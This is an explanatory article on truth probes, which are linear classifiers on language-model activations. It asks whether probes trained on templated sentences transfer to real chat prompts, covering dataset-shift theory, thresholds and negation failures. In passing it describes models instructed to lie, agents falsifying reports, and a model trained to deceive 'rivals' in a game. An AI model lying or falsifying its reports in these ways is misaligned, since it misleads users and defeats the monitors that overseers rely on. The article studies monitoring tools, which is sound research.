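# Do truth probes trained on templated statements work on real user prompts?

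## Truth probes, template data and real prompts

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Developers want one because models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which makes a model's text poor evidence of its own accuracy. Ignorance is not always the reason for these falsehoods. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a finding that assistants give more false answers to users whose biographies suggest little education. Most truth probes are trained on short, templated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A monitor in a working product would face long and messy conversations instead, and it is an open question how much of a probe's accuracy would carry over to them.

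### Activations and how to fit a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probes one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in detail. This model has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, and anyone fitting a probe has to choose which to use.

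Researchers usually train a truth probe on the last token's activation at a layer near the middle of the model. Each activation depends only on its own token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice by giving LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asking whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same sentence about Toronto. Most replacements had little effect, but three groups moved the answer towards "TRUE": those over the city's name, those over the statement's final word and full stop, and those at the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The researchers took the activations around the full stop to hold a summary of the statement, so they applied their probes there. In the largest model they tested, the same pattern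 appeared for sentences about cities but not for sentences about Spanish words.

A linear probe is a single weight vector *w*, as long as the activation. With logistic regression, the probability that a statement is true is

p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation over the training set, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure adjusts *w* until the known labels of the training statements come out as probable as possible. The other common method needs no such search. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

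*w* = *μ*(true) − *μ*(false).

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. If some other feature of the sentences partly overlaps with truth in activation space, logistic regression tilts *w* away from that feature to separate the training examples more cleanly, and *w* may no longer match the direction along which truth varies. Marks and Tegmark found that, in seven of eight conditions, adding the difference of means to an activation or subtracting it changed the model's own true-or-false answers more than using directions from other methods did.

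Researchers call *w* the truth direction. To score a new input, they run the model on it, take the activation at the same layer and position, subtract *μ* and multiply by *w*. This formula returns a number for any input, even one unlike the training sentences, such as a tax question or a poem.

### Template sentences

Marks and Tegmark built most of their training data by filling slots in sentence templates. Azaria and Mitchell had done much the same slightly earlier, using tables of facts, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023).

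| Set | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) |
| Negated cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | The city of Baghdad is not in China. (true) |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]. | Any two city statements; false if either is false |
| Azaria and Mitchell, elements | One property per element, from a table | The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34. (false) |
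| Azaria and Mitchell, cities | One property per city, from a table | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba. (true) |

These datasets were built carefully. For the cities, Marks and Tegmark kept only places with more than 500,000 people and dropped city-states and cities that share a name. They chose wrong countries as often as those countries appeared in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" would not be true more often than others. In the conjunctions, each half is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the whole sentence is true half the time. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 sentences on six topics. The general science sentences came from ChatGPT instead of a table, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 of those facts because a human checker doubted their labels.

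Templates are useful for this work because their labels are clean and their facts are easy enough that a probe's failure is unlikely to mean the model lacks the fact. They also let researchers separate truth from properties that usually accompany it, such as the probability of the text. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and text probability correlate at 0.85 for the city sentences and at −0.63 for the negated ones, because "France" is still the most likely next word after "Paris is not in". A probe that had learned only to recognise probable text would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

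Early results were encouraging. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA2-7b. Accuracy varied widely by topic; with LLaMA2-7b, it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Marks and Tegmark reported that probes fitted on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and its reverse) correctly labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translation sentences in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. The workshop version of *The Geometry of Truth* concluded that language models represent truth linearly, but the later version limits this claim to sufficiently large models.

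Those claims date from 2023 and concern models that have long been surpassed and sentences with no conversation around them. Critics had already shown that some early probes failed on sentences containing "not", which is one reason the negated sets exist. Researchers still use the data, however, and Poulis and colleagues start from the cities sentences.

### What users type

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that people shared publicly from five chatbot services. The conversations average 4.62 turns, with 135 tokens per user message and 1,115 per reply. They cover 95 languages, with 61.8% in English and 18.0% in Japanese. These conversations may not be typical, because people probably share their longer and better ones. WildChat, a larger collection that did not depend on sharing, averages only 1.61 turns. Conversations in both collections still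 differ greatly from a template sentence of about eight words, and not only in length.

- Chat software wraps every message in markers that show whose turn it is, so the last token may be a marker where the template had a full stop.
- Claims arrive with instructions attached. Even a mild one, such as asking whether the following is correct, changes what the model is computing when it reaches the end of the sentence.
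- In a conversation of several turns, "the second one is older" has a truth value only in the light of earlier messages.
- Users misspell things and choose odd words. Azaria and Mitchell give a small example: their classifier scored "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" at 0.99, the same sentence with the name misspelt at 0.71, and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" at 0.05, although all three are true.
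- Other languages were outside the early tests. Azaria and Mitchell worked only in English.
- Many claims are vague, or true in part. All three human judges marked as false a generated sentence giving Lima one hour of sunshine a day, which is about right in winter. A reply of a thousand tokens can hold dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, and a single label no longer fits it.
- The model writes the answers itself. Its errors tend to be plausible, like placing a Moroccan town in Niger, whereas a template may put Baghdad in China.

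### Truth, correctness and lying

Researchers have used the name "truth probe" for detectors of at least three different things: false statements in the input, incorrect answers, and lies. Suppose a user writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" The user's statement is false, so a detector of false input should flag it. If the model replies that the capital is Canberra, a detector of incorrect answers should not flag the reply. A weak model might reply "Yes" because it has the fact wrong, which makes the answer incorrect but not a lie. A better model might have the fact right and still reply "Yes" because it was instructed to agree with customers. That is a lie on the usual definition, stating something one believes to be false.

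Marks and Tegmark studied only the truth of statements in the input. They explicitly excluded question answering, deception and compliance, their word for when a model states a falsehood because the prompt asked for one. Many later uses of their data go beyond what they claimed for it.

Work on the correctness of answers needs different labels. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) put trivia questions to three small models, sampled 32 answers to each question, and marked an answer correct if it roughly matched the reference text. Right and wrong answers also differ in length and phrasing, so a probe can score well by picking up those cues. To address this, they appended the word "True" or "False" to every answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word correctly described the answer, so length alone no longer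 predicts the label.

Lying is the hardest target because the label depends on what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in for belief, the position the model takes consistently when it answers as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore counts as lying when it says the Earth is flat. The paper acknowledges that such role-play is not a clear case of deception, but includes it because the reader receives the same false content. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting a model to speak as a historical figure changed its statements a great deal but its truth-probe scores only a little, which is some evidence that the internal signal changes little during role-play.

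How well a truth probe works can also depend on what the user expects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) placed Azaria and Mitchell's sentences after a request to play a dishonest person, so that true sentences violated the request. Probes that generalized well across several kinds of truth did poorly on these sentences.

### Ranking and thresholds

Most papers report a probe's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 the probe ranks negatives above positives more often than not. A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that score above that threshold.

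Suppose a probe scores ten statements, five false and five true. A higher score means "more likely false", so the false statements are the positives. On template prompts, the false statements score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and the true ones score 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The false statement scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one false and one true statement, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. A threshold of 5.5 flags four of the five false statements and none of the true ones. Now suppose a new prompt format raises or lowers every score by four points while the threshold stays at 5.5.

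| | False statements | True statements | AUROC | Caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template prompts | 9, 8, 7, 6, 3 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.92 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All scores up by 4 | 13, 12, 11, 10, 7 | 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 | 0.92 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All scores down by 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 | 1, 0, −2, −3, −4 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The order never changes, so neither does the AUROC. The monitor has nonetheless become a nuisance in one case and useless in the other.

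A linear probe can have this fault. If a chat format adds the same vector *c* to every activation, the score becomes *w* · (*h* + *c* − *μ*), which is the old score plus the constant *w* · *c*. Sturgeon and colleagues found such offsets when they placed statements inside a chat turn, so they report differences between scores instead of raw values.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell found that the default threshold of a truth classifier worked poorly on new text. They trained the classifier on their true-false set and applied it to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. With the last layer as input, it had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62% at the default threshold of 0.5. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true when just under half were. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, on average 0.87, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The sample is small, but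 the probe clearly separated true from false sentences better than the 62% accuracy suggested. Choosing the new threshold required human labels from the new distribution.

The gap can be much wider at the strict thresholds that monitors use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied probes that flag harmful prompts, changing the underlying model while keeping the prompts fixed. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons.

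Strict thresholds matter because most traffic is harmless. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, a probe with a 1% false positive rate flags 999 honest replies. Even if it catches half the lies, only about one in twenty flagged replies is a lie. A probe with a high AUROC can still catch fewer than half the lies at that rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, and 56.8% at 2%.

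The data used to set a probe's threshold also matters. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set the threshold so that their probe flags 1% of completions from Alpaca, a collection of single-turn instructions and answers. Yan and colleagues report that Alpaca's replies average 65 tokens, about a seventeenth of the average in their own collection, so a probe that flags 1% of Alpaca completions may flag a different percentage of replies in real chats.

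A probe trained without chat formatting can also be worse at ranking true answers above false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on bare sentences about cities and Spanish words. They trained a second on the same sentences placed in the assistant's turn of a chat, using activations at the marker that ends the turn. On answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave either as itself or in the role of someone with false beliefs, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.628 and the second 0.899. The first probe's scores for true and false answers overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

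## What theory says about moving a probe to new prompts

Statisticians have long studied what happens when someone fits a classifier on one kind of data and uses it on another. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call the problem dataset shift. They define it as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. For a truth probe, the input *x* is a statement or a conversation, and the label *y* is "true" or "false". The probability of drawing a given input with a given label splits in two ways:

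p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y).

Here p(y | x) is the probability that input *x* has label *y*, and p(x | y) is the probability of input *x* among items with label *y*. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes between training and deployment.

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. Real prompts differ from templates, but any given input would have the same label in both places.
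- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes. The same input is more likely to be true in one place than in the other.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. False statements become rarer, say, but the ones that remain look as they did before.

Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), defining it only as a change in p(x). In *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), Kimura and Hino attribute to him the fuller definition, in which p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. Usage is still inconsistent, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that uses the term for a change in p(y | x), which is nearly the opposite. They reserve "concept shift" for cases where p(x) stays fixed, and in 2012 they considered a simultaneous change in p(x) and p(y | x)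 impossible to solve.

Label shift alone cannot explain a falling AUROC. If the distribution of scores within each class, true and false, stays the same, then so do the AUROC, the hit rate and the false positive rate. Only the share of alarms that are mistaken changes, as in the example of 100 lies among 100,000 replies. Pure label shift is also unlikely here, because it would require false statements in chats to resemble templated ones such as "The city of Baghdad is in China".

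Covariate shift need not harm a probe either. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, ordinary maximum likelihood is still optimal if the family of models contains the true relation between input and label. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, explain that if the family does not contain that relation, the best available fit depends on where the inputs lie. For example, a straight line fitted to the same curve, y = x², has a slope of 1 if the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 if they lie evenly between 2 and 3. A linear probe is also a straight-line model, so covariate shift can harm it whenever the language model's encoding of truth is not exactly linear.

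### A probe with two features

A probe trained on too narrow a dataset can fail even if the model encodes truth perfectly linearly. Suppose a model's activations hold just two numbers. One is truth, equal to 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The other is 3 times truth times the sentence's polarity (1 for affirmative, −1 for negated), so it is larger in magnitude. This second number can naturally be read as association, because it is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without the word "not".

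A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences subtracts (−1, −3) from (1, 3). The result is (2, 6), which points in the direction (1, 3).

| Sentence | Truth | Association | Score along (1, 3) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Paris is in China. (false) | −1 | −3 | −10 | −1 |
| Paris is not in China. (true) | 1 | −3 | −8 | 1 |
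| Paris is not in France. (false) | −1 | 3 | 8 | −1 |

The probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly, so its AUROC on negated sentences is 0. The direction (1, 0) would have worked on all four, and it also separates the affirmative sentences perfectly, so the training labels don't rule it out. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would still produce (1, 3), because it achieves the same separation with a shorter weight vector.

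Marks and Tegmark proposed this mechanism, with "close association" as their example of the misleading feature. They predicted that adding negated sentences to the training set would help, and the arithmetic supports this. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, the average true sentence is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so association averages to zero in both groups.

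How badly the probe fails depends on the size of the misleading feature. If association has size *a* instead of 3, a true negated sentence scores 1 − *a*², so the probe inverts only when *a* is greater than 1. The cosine similarity between the directions for affirmative and negated sentences is (1 − *a*²)/(1 + *a*²), which is near −1 for large *a*, 0 when *a* is 1, and 1 when *a* is 0. Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements in LLaMA-2-13B: the city sentences and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and along a common direction in later layers. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler studied the same problem across several model families in *Truth is Universal* and describe a two-dimensional truth subspace in which affirmative and negated statements separate along different directions. Adding an instruction can also change the direction. Poulis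 and colleagues found mostly low cosine similarity between directions fitted on bare statements and directions fitted after an instruction to judge correctness.

In a mixed stream of prompts the failure can hide. If a share *q* of the sentences is negated and half of each kind are true, the probe misclassifies a share *q* of them at a threshold of zero. Its AUROC is 1 − *q*², because a true sentence ranks below a false one only when both are negated. With 30% negated sentences, AUROC is 0.91 and accuracy is 70%. (Random scatter in the scores would lower the AUROC, since only two points separate 8 from 10.)

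### Text, activations and scores

Whether this failure counts as covariate shift depends on what one takes the input to be.

If the input is the text, the label of a factual sentence depends only on the sentence and the state of the world. "Paris is in France" is as true in a chat as in a template file. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, points out that when the input determines the label, p(y | x) is always 0 or 1, and any two distributions satisfy the condition for covariate shift. The exceptions are facts that change over time, vague claims on which judges disagree, and phrases such as "the second one" when the input leaves out the earlier messages. The condition therefore nearly holds, but this helps little because it holds even when the two distributions have no inputs in common. In that case, as Tasche notes, the labels in deployment can't be learned from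 any amount of training data.

If no two texts produce the same activation, the activation determines the label in principle, and covariate shift carries over from the text to the activations. This guarantee is weak because, if the model lacks the relevant fact, working out the label from the activation might require an encyclopedia. Tasche proved that covariate shift carries over to a reduced set of inputs for every deployment distribution that the training data cover if and only if the reduced set is sufficient. A reduced set is sufficient if it predicts the label in the training data as well as the full input does.

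It is hard to ensure that the training data cover the inputs a probe will meet in deployment. Formally, any set of inputs with zero probability in training must also have zero probability in deployment. This requirement, here called overlap, is very demanding in practice because activations have so many dimensions. Suppose the 4,096 numbers in an activation varied independently, and a chat format shifted each by a tenth of its standard deviation. Anyone guessing from a single number whether an activation came from a template or a chat would be wrong 48% of the time. But the small shifts add up to a distance of 6.4 standard deviations, so a guess that used all 4,096 numbers would be wrong less than once in a thousand. The numbers in real activations are not independent, but chats also differ from templates by much more than a small uniform shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*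 (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations, neither of which a template set contains.

A linear probe then reduces each activation to one number, its score. Two inputs that are far apart in activation space can have almost the same score. In the example, "Paris is in France" is at (1, 3) and "Paris is not in France" is at (−1, 3), but their scores are 10 and 8, which both round to 10 at the nearest ten. Affirmative sentences with a rounded score of 10 are always true, while negated sentences with that score are always false. The relation between score and label has reversed, although no point in the two-dimensional space has changed its label.

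The same failure can therefore be called covariate shift with missing overlap, based on the activations, or concept shift, based on the scores. Tasche's theorem does not rule out this failure, even though the score predicts the label perfectly in the training data. The theorem covers only deployment inputs that overlap with the training inputs, and the negated sentences do not.

Reducing the number of dimensions improves overlap but can bias the loss estimate. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) proves that a linear projection to fewer dimensions increases the effective sample size, roughly the number of training examples that count towards an estimate for the new distribution. However, *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) explains that after the projection, even exact importance weights no longer give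 an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment, because the projection may have altered the relation between input and label.

Turning the score into an alarm discards even more information. In one of Tasche's examples, applied here to a truth probe, true statements have scores centred on 0 and false ones on 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of the statements are false. In deployment, the scores centre on 2.5, but the probability that a statement with a given score is false is the same as in training. About 76% of the deployed statements are then false. Suppose a developer sets the alarm threshold at the score where true and false were equally likely in training, counts the alarms, and assumes that they are as reliable as before. The developer would estimate that about 63% of the statements are false. This estimate is too low because covariate shift holds exactly for the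 score but not for the alarm.

### When the label itself changes

The label's meaning has changed if the same input, including the earlier conversation, the date and the model, would have a different correct label in deployment than in training. Negated sentences, as in the example, only appear to change the meaning, since "true" means the same thing throughout. The meaning does change if the training labels recorded whether statements match the real world and the deployed monitor has to check whether they match a supplied story. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly distinguishes factuality from what it calls contextual truthfulness, which can include fiction. Moving from incorrect answers to lies also changes the label, since an honest mistake is not a lie.

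Definitions can also differ over statements that are neither true nor false. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate true statements from everything else, made controlled changes to the labels, and measured how far the probe's boundary moved. The activations stayed the same, so any movement came from the change in definition.

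A very low AUROC doesn't show whether the meaning of "true" has changed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on lies told where the user expected lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth. Truth and compliance with the user's expectation are opposed in that training set, so the probe may have learned compliance. The two-feature probe also inverts, even though the meaning of "true" stays the same.

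Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to study this ambiguity. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit, and the model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always identical, so training a probe to detect one produces the same probe as training it to detect the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them must sum to 1.

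Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived rivals every time. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 for the true bit, so the bit was still linearly decodable. However, this second probe had about twice as many examples as well as labelled rival trials, and since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a retained copy.

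Good results on the original kind of data cannot show which of the two labels a probe has learned. Jayabahu compared two truth probes for Llama-3.1-8B on one wording of the system prompt. One was trained on that wording, and the other was carried over from a reference wording. Both were perfect on ally trials that neither had seen, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

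### Causes of failure and their remedies

Knowing why a probe failed is more useful to a developer than naming the shift, because the cause determines what can repair it. Small changes to the two-feature model can illustrate each cause.

| Cause | In the two-feature model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that held only in the templates | Association matches truth in affirmative sentences and opposes it in negated ones | Add labelled sentences in which the shortcut and truth disagree |
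| Missing overlap | A third number is constant in templates and carries part of the truth signal in chats | Label examples from the missing region and retrain |
| A shifted threshold | The chat format adds 12 to every score | Choose a new threshold |
| A changed target | A sentence at (1, 3) used to count as true and now counts as false | Relabel the data under the new definition and retrain |
| Truth no longer linearly readable | The truth number disappears, leaving only polarity and association | Use a nonlinear probe, or a different layer or token |

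A shortcut is often the easiest problem to fix, because researchers who know what it is can write a few extra examples themselves, without any user data. Negation was easy to think of, but the rhythm of a template or the rarity of a city's name may not be. A shortcut is also a case of missing overlap in the full activation space, as the negated sentences showed. When developers don't know the shape of the missing region, they need samples from deployment. Weighting the existing examples can't fill that region, because none of them are in it.

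How different a prompt looks to a human reader poorly predicts how much a probe's performance will drop. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested several changes separately within one task, medical question answering. Changing the register, such as the level of formality, left the truth direction largely intact. Negation broke the probes, as did moving between two collections of exam questions that a reader might expect to be nearly interchangeable.

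A shifted threshold is the only cause in the table that does not change the AUROC, and correcting it takes relatively few labels. When the target has changed, by contrast, old labels may be wrong under the new definition, and collecting more of them makes the probe more confident in the wrong answer.

The last cause is easy to mistake for the model no longer representing truth. If only polarity and association remain, a sentence is true when the two have the same sign and false when they differ. No straight line separates the true sentences from the false ones, but the sign of the product does. Jayabahu's game has the same structure, since the true bit is the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. A linear probe that could read only the prescribed answer and the speaker's role would fail. Refitting on labelled deployment data helps to distinguish these cases. If a new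 linear probe succeeds, truth is still linearly readable, and if only a nonlinear probe succeeds, truth is present in another form. Poor transfer alone cannot establish either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* makes the related point that weak generalization by particular probes does not rule out a truth direction that works across domains.

### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. It does not assume that p(y | x) stays the same. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, the bound for a classifier *h* is

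ε_deploy(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ *d* + λ.

The first two symbols are the classifier's error rates in deployment and on the training distribution. Any two linear probes may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and the divergence *d* is twice the largest such gap over all pairs of probes. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, training plus deployment, that any single linear probe can achieve.

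The proof compares *h* with the probe that achieves λ, called the joint probe. If *h* makes a mistake in deployment, either the joint probe makes the same mistake or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment exceeds their rate in training by at most ½ *d*. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the joint probe's deployment error, ½ *d*, and both probes' training errors gives the bound.

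When the two-feature probe is trained on affirmative sentences and deployed on negated ones, its training error is 0 and its deployment error is 1. The direction (1, 0) classifies every sentence of both kinds correctly, so λ is 0. The directions (1, 3) and (1, 0) always agree on affirmative sentences and always disagree on negated ones, so *d* is 2. The bound, which is training error plus *d*/2 plus λ, is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, equal to the deployment error. If the family instead contains only thresholds on the rounded score, *d* is 0, because both kinds of sentence score 10 half the time and −10 half the time. No rule on that score can classify both kinds correctly, and λ is 1. The same change in sentences therefore contributes to the bound through *d* when viewed as covariate shift in the activations, and through λ when viewed as concept shift in the score.

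For truth probes, λ is the lowest combined error that any one direction and threshold can achieve on template sentences and real prompts. If λ is small, a general truth direction exists, and the templates merely failed to pick it out. If λ is large, no linear probe does well on both, so no probe that fits the templates could do well on real prompts. Measuring λ requires true-or-false labels for deployment data, which a developer relying on templates does not have. Ben-David and colleagues assume in most of their discussion that λ is small, but whether it is small for a probe moving from city sentences to long conversations is the main point in dispute.

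The divergence needs no such labels. A developer can mix unlabelled template and chat activations, train a classifier to tell which is which, and convert its error rate *e* into an estimate of roughly 2(1 − 2*e*). The result is likely to be discouraging. If the classifier errs 1% of the time, ½ *d* is 0.98, and a probe with 2% error on templates gets a bound of 100% before λ is added. The sampling term is worse. It is

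4 √[(2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*],

where *m* is the number of unlabelled examples from each side, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *v* measures the flexibility of the family, 4,097 for linear probes on 4,096 numbers. With 100,000 examples from each side and a 5% chance of failure, this term alone is about 4, when no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 260 million.

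A probe can still work when the bound is useless. If chat formatting moves every activation in a direction that doesn't affect the probe's output, the templates and chats are perfectly separable, but the probe's accuracy doesn't change. The divergence may still work as a rough warning in some settings. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimated it from the activations of networks that predict human-readable concepts and found a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors on new data. Such a correlation can hold only while λ stays small or rises along with the divergence. Two sets of chats with identical activations and opposite labels would have the same divergence from the templates, but a probe that classified every item in one set correctly would misclassify every item in the other.

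## Experiments that change the prompt around the same statement

Researchers can test a truth probe on new prompts by keeping the facts fixed and changing only the wording, instruction or format. If a probe correctly labels "The city of Paris is in France" on its own but fails when a question comes first, the model probably still represents the fact, and the failure more likely comes from a change in the activation or in the token that the probe reads. These experiments can isolate one cause at a time, which a test on a new dataset cannot. However, most of them use small models and short sentences, and are far less varied than real conversations.

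### Negation

One of the earliest tests of this kind added "not" to statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's small neural-network probes on LLaMA 30b. They tested the probes on negated versions of the science and company sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", after training them only on affirmative sentences about other topics.

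| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Science, negated | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, negated, with more training data | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, affirmative | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Companies, negated, with more training data | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

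About half of the negated sentences are true, so five of the six original results on them are worse than guessing. Accuracy on the science test never rose above about 60%, even though the additional training data included the affirmative version of every test sentence and 550 negated sentences about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. The probe in the theory section's two-feature example fails in the same way, except that its answers are completely inverted.

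*Truth is Universal* traced the failure to two directions in activation space, which play the same roles as truth and association in that example. One is a general truth direction. The other is a polarity-sensitive direction, along which affirmative statements score higher when they are true and negated statements score higher when they are false.

Bürger and his co-authors used both kinds of sentence to separate the directions and built a classifier called TTPD, which labelled 94% of simple statements correctly. In scenarios where LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced lies after introductory context, TTPD reached 95% accuracy and ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. This is good evidence that covering negation in the training data helps with much more than negated statements. A reader of Bürger's summary asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of narrower features that could diverge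 on other inputs, such as French text. Bürger replied that the team could not rule this out, because nobody can test every possible shift.

### The choice of layer

The size of the negation problem depends heavily on the layer. Poulis and colleagues studied this in two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a separate logistic-regression probe at every layer for each of nine tasks.

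| Task | What the statement requires |
|---|---|
| City | One fact, as in "The city of Paris is in France" |
| Negated city | One fact and a "not" |
| Two cities joined | Two facts, both of which must hold |
| Counting, two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", then two names |
| Counting, five cities | The same, with five names |
| Counting, six cities | Separate counts for two countries |
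| Arithmetic, three tasks | An equation with one, two or three operations |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the city probe was almost perfect on new city sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always scored false sentences above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated sentences. A developer who tested only affirmative sentences could not tell the layers where the probe generalizes to negation from those where it reverses true and false.

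Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each of Bürger's two directions explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger's team analysed, each explained about a third. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-sensitive direction's share was falling. This suggests that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of the model.

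Moving to a later layer therefore solves much of the negation problem, but no single layer is best for every task. Truth becomes readable in early layers for the simple city tasks, but much later for the arithmetic and longer counting tasks.

### Adding a question before the statement

The same study compared bare statements with statements inside an instruction. The main instruction put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Other versions used questions about whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, or whether the model could evaluate its truthfulness. In each case the probe read the activation at the last token, the full stop for a bare statement and the colon for one inside an instruction.

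For the city, negated and joined sentences, the truth directions with and without the instruction were almost at right angles. For arithmetic and counting, they were more alike in the last layers. Directions fitted under different instructions closely resembled one another. Some of this resemblance could come from these prompts all ending in "Answer:", so it doesn't show on its own that a question's exact wording matters little.

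Two probe directions can be at right angles and still classify every statement the same way. If true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), both (1, 0) and (0, 1) separate them perfectly. Transfer is therefore a better test than the angle, and the transfer results were mixed. When Poulis and colleagues applied bare-statement probes to instructed prompts, the city and negated-city probes lost a lot of AUROC at some layers and much less at others. The counting probes consistently showed a large gap. The arithmetic probes got worse but did not collapse. Their largest drop came at layer 12, where the single-operation probe had an AUROC of only about 0.65 even on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

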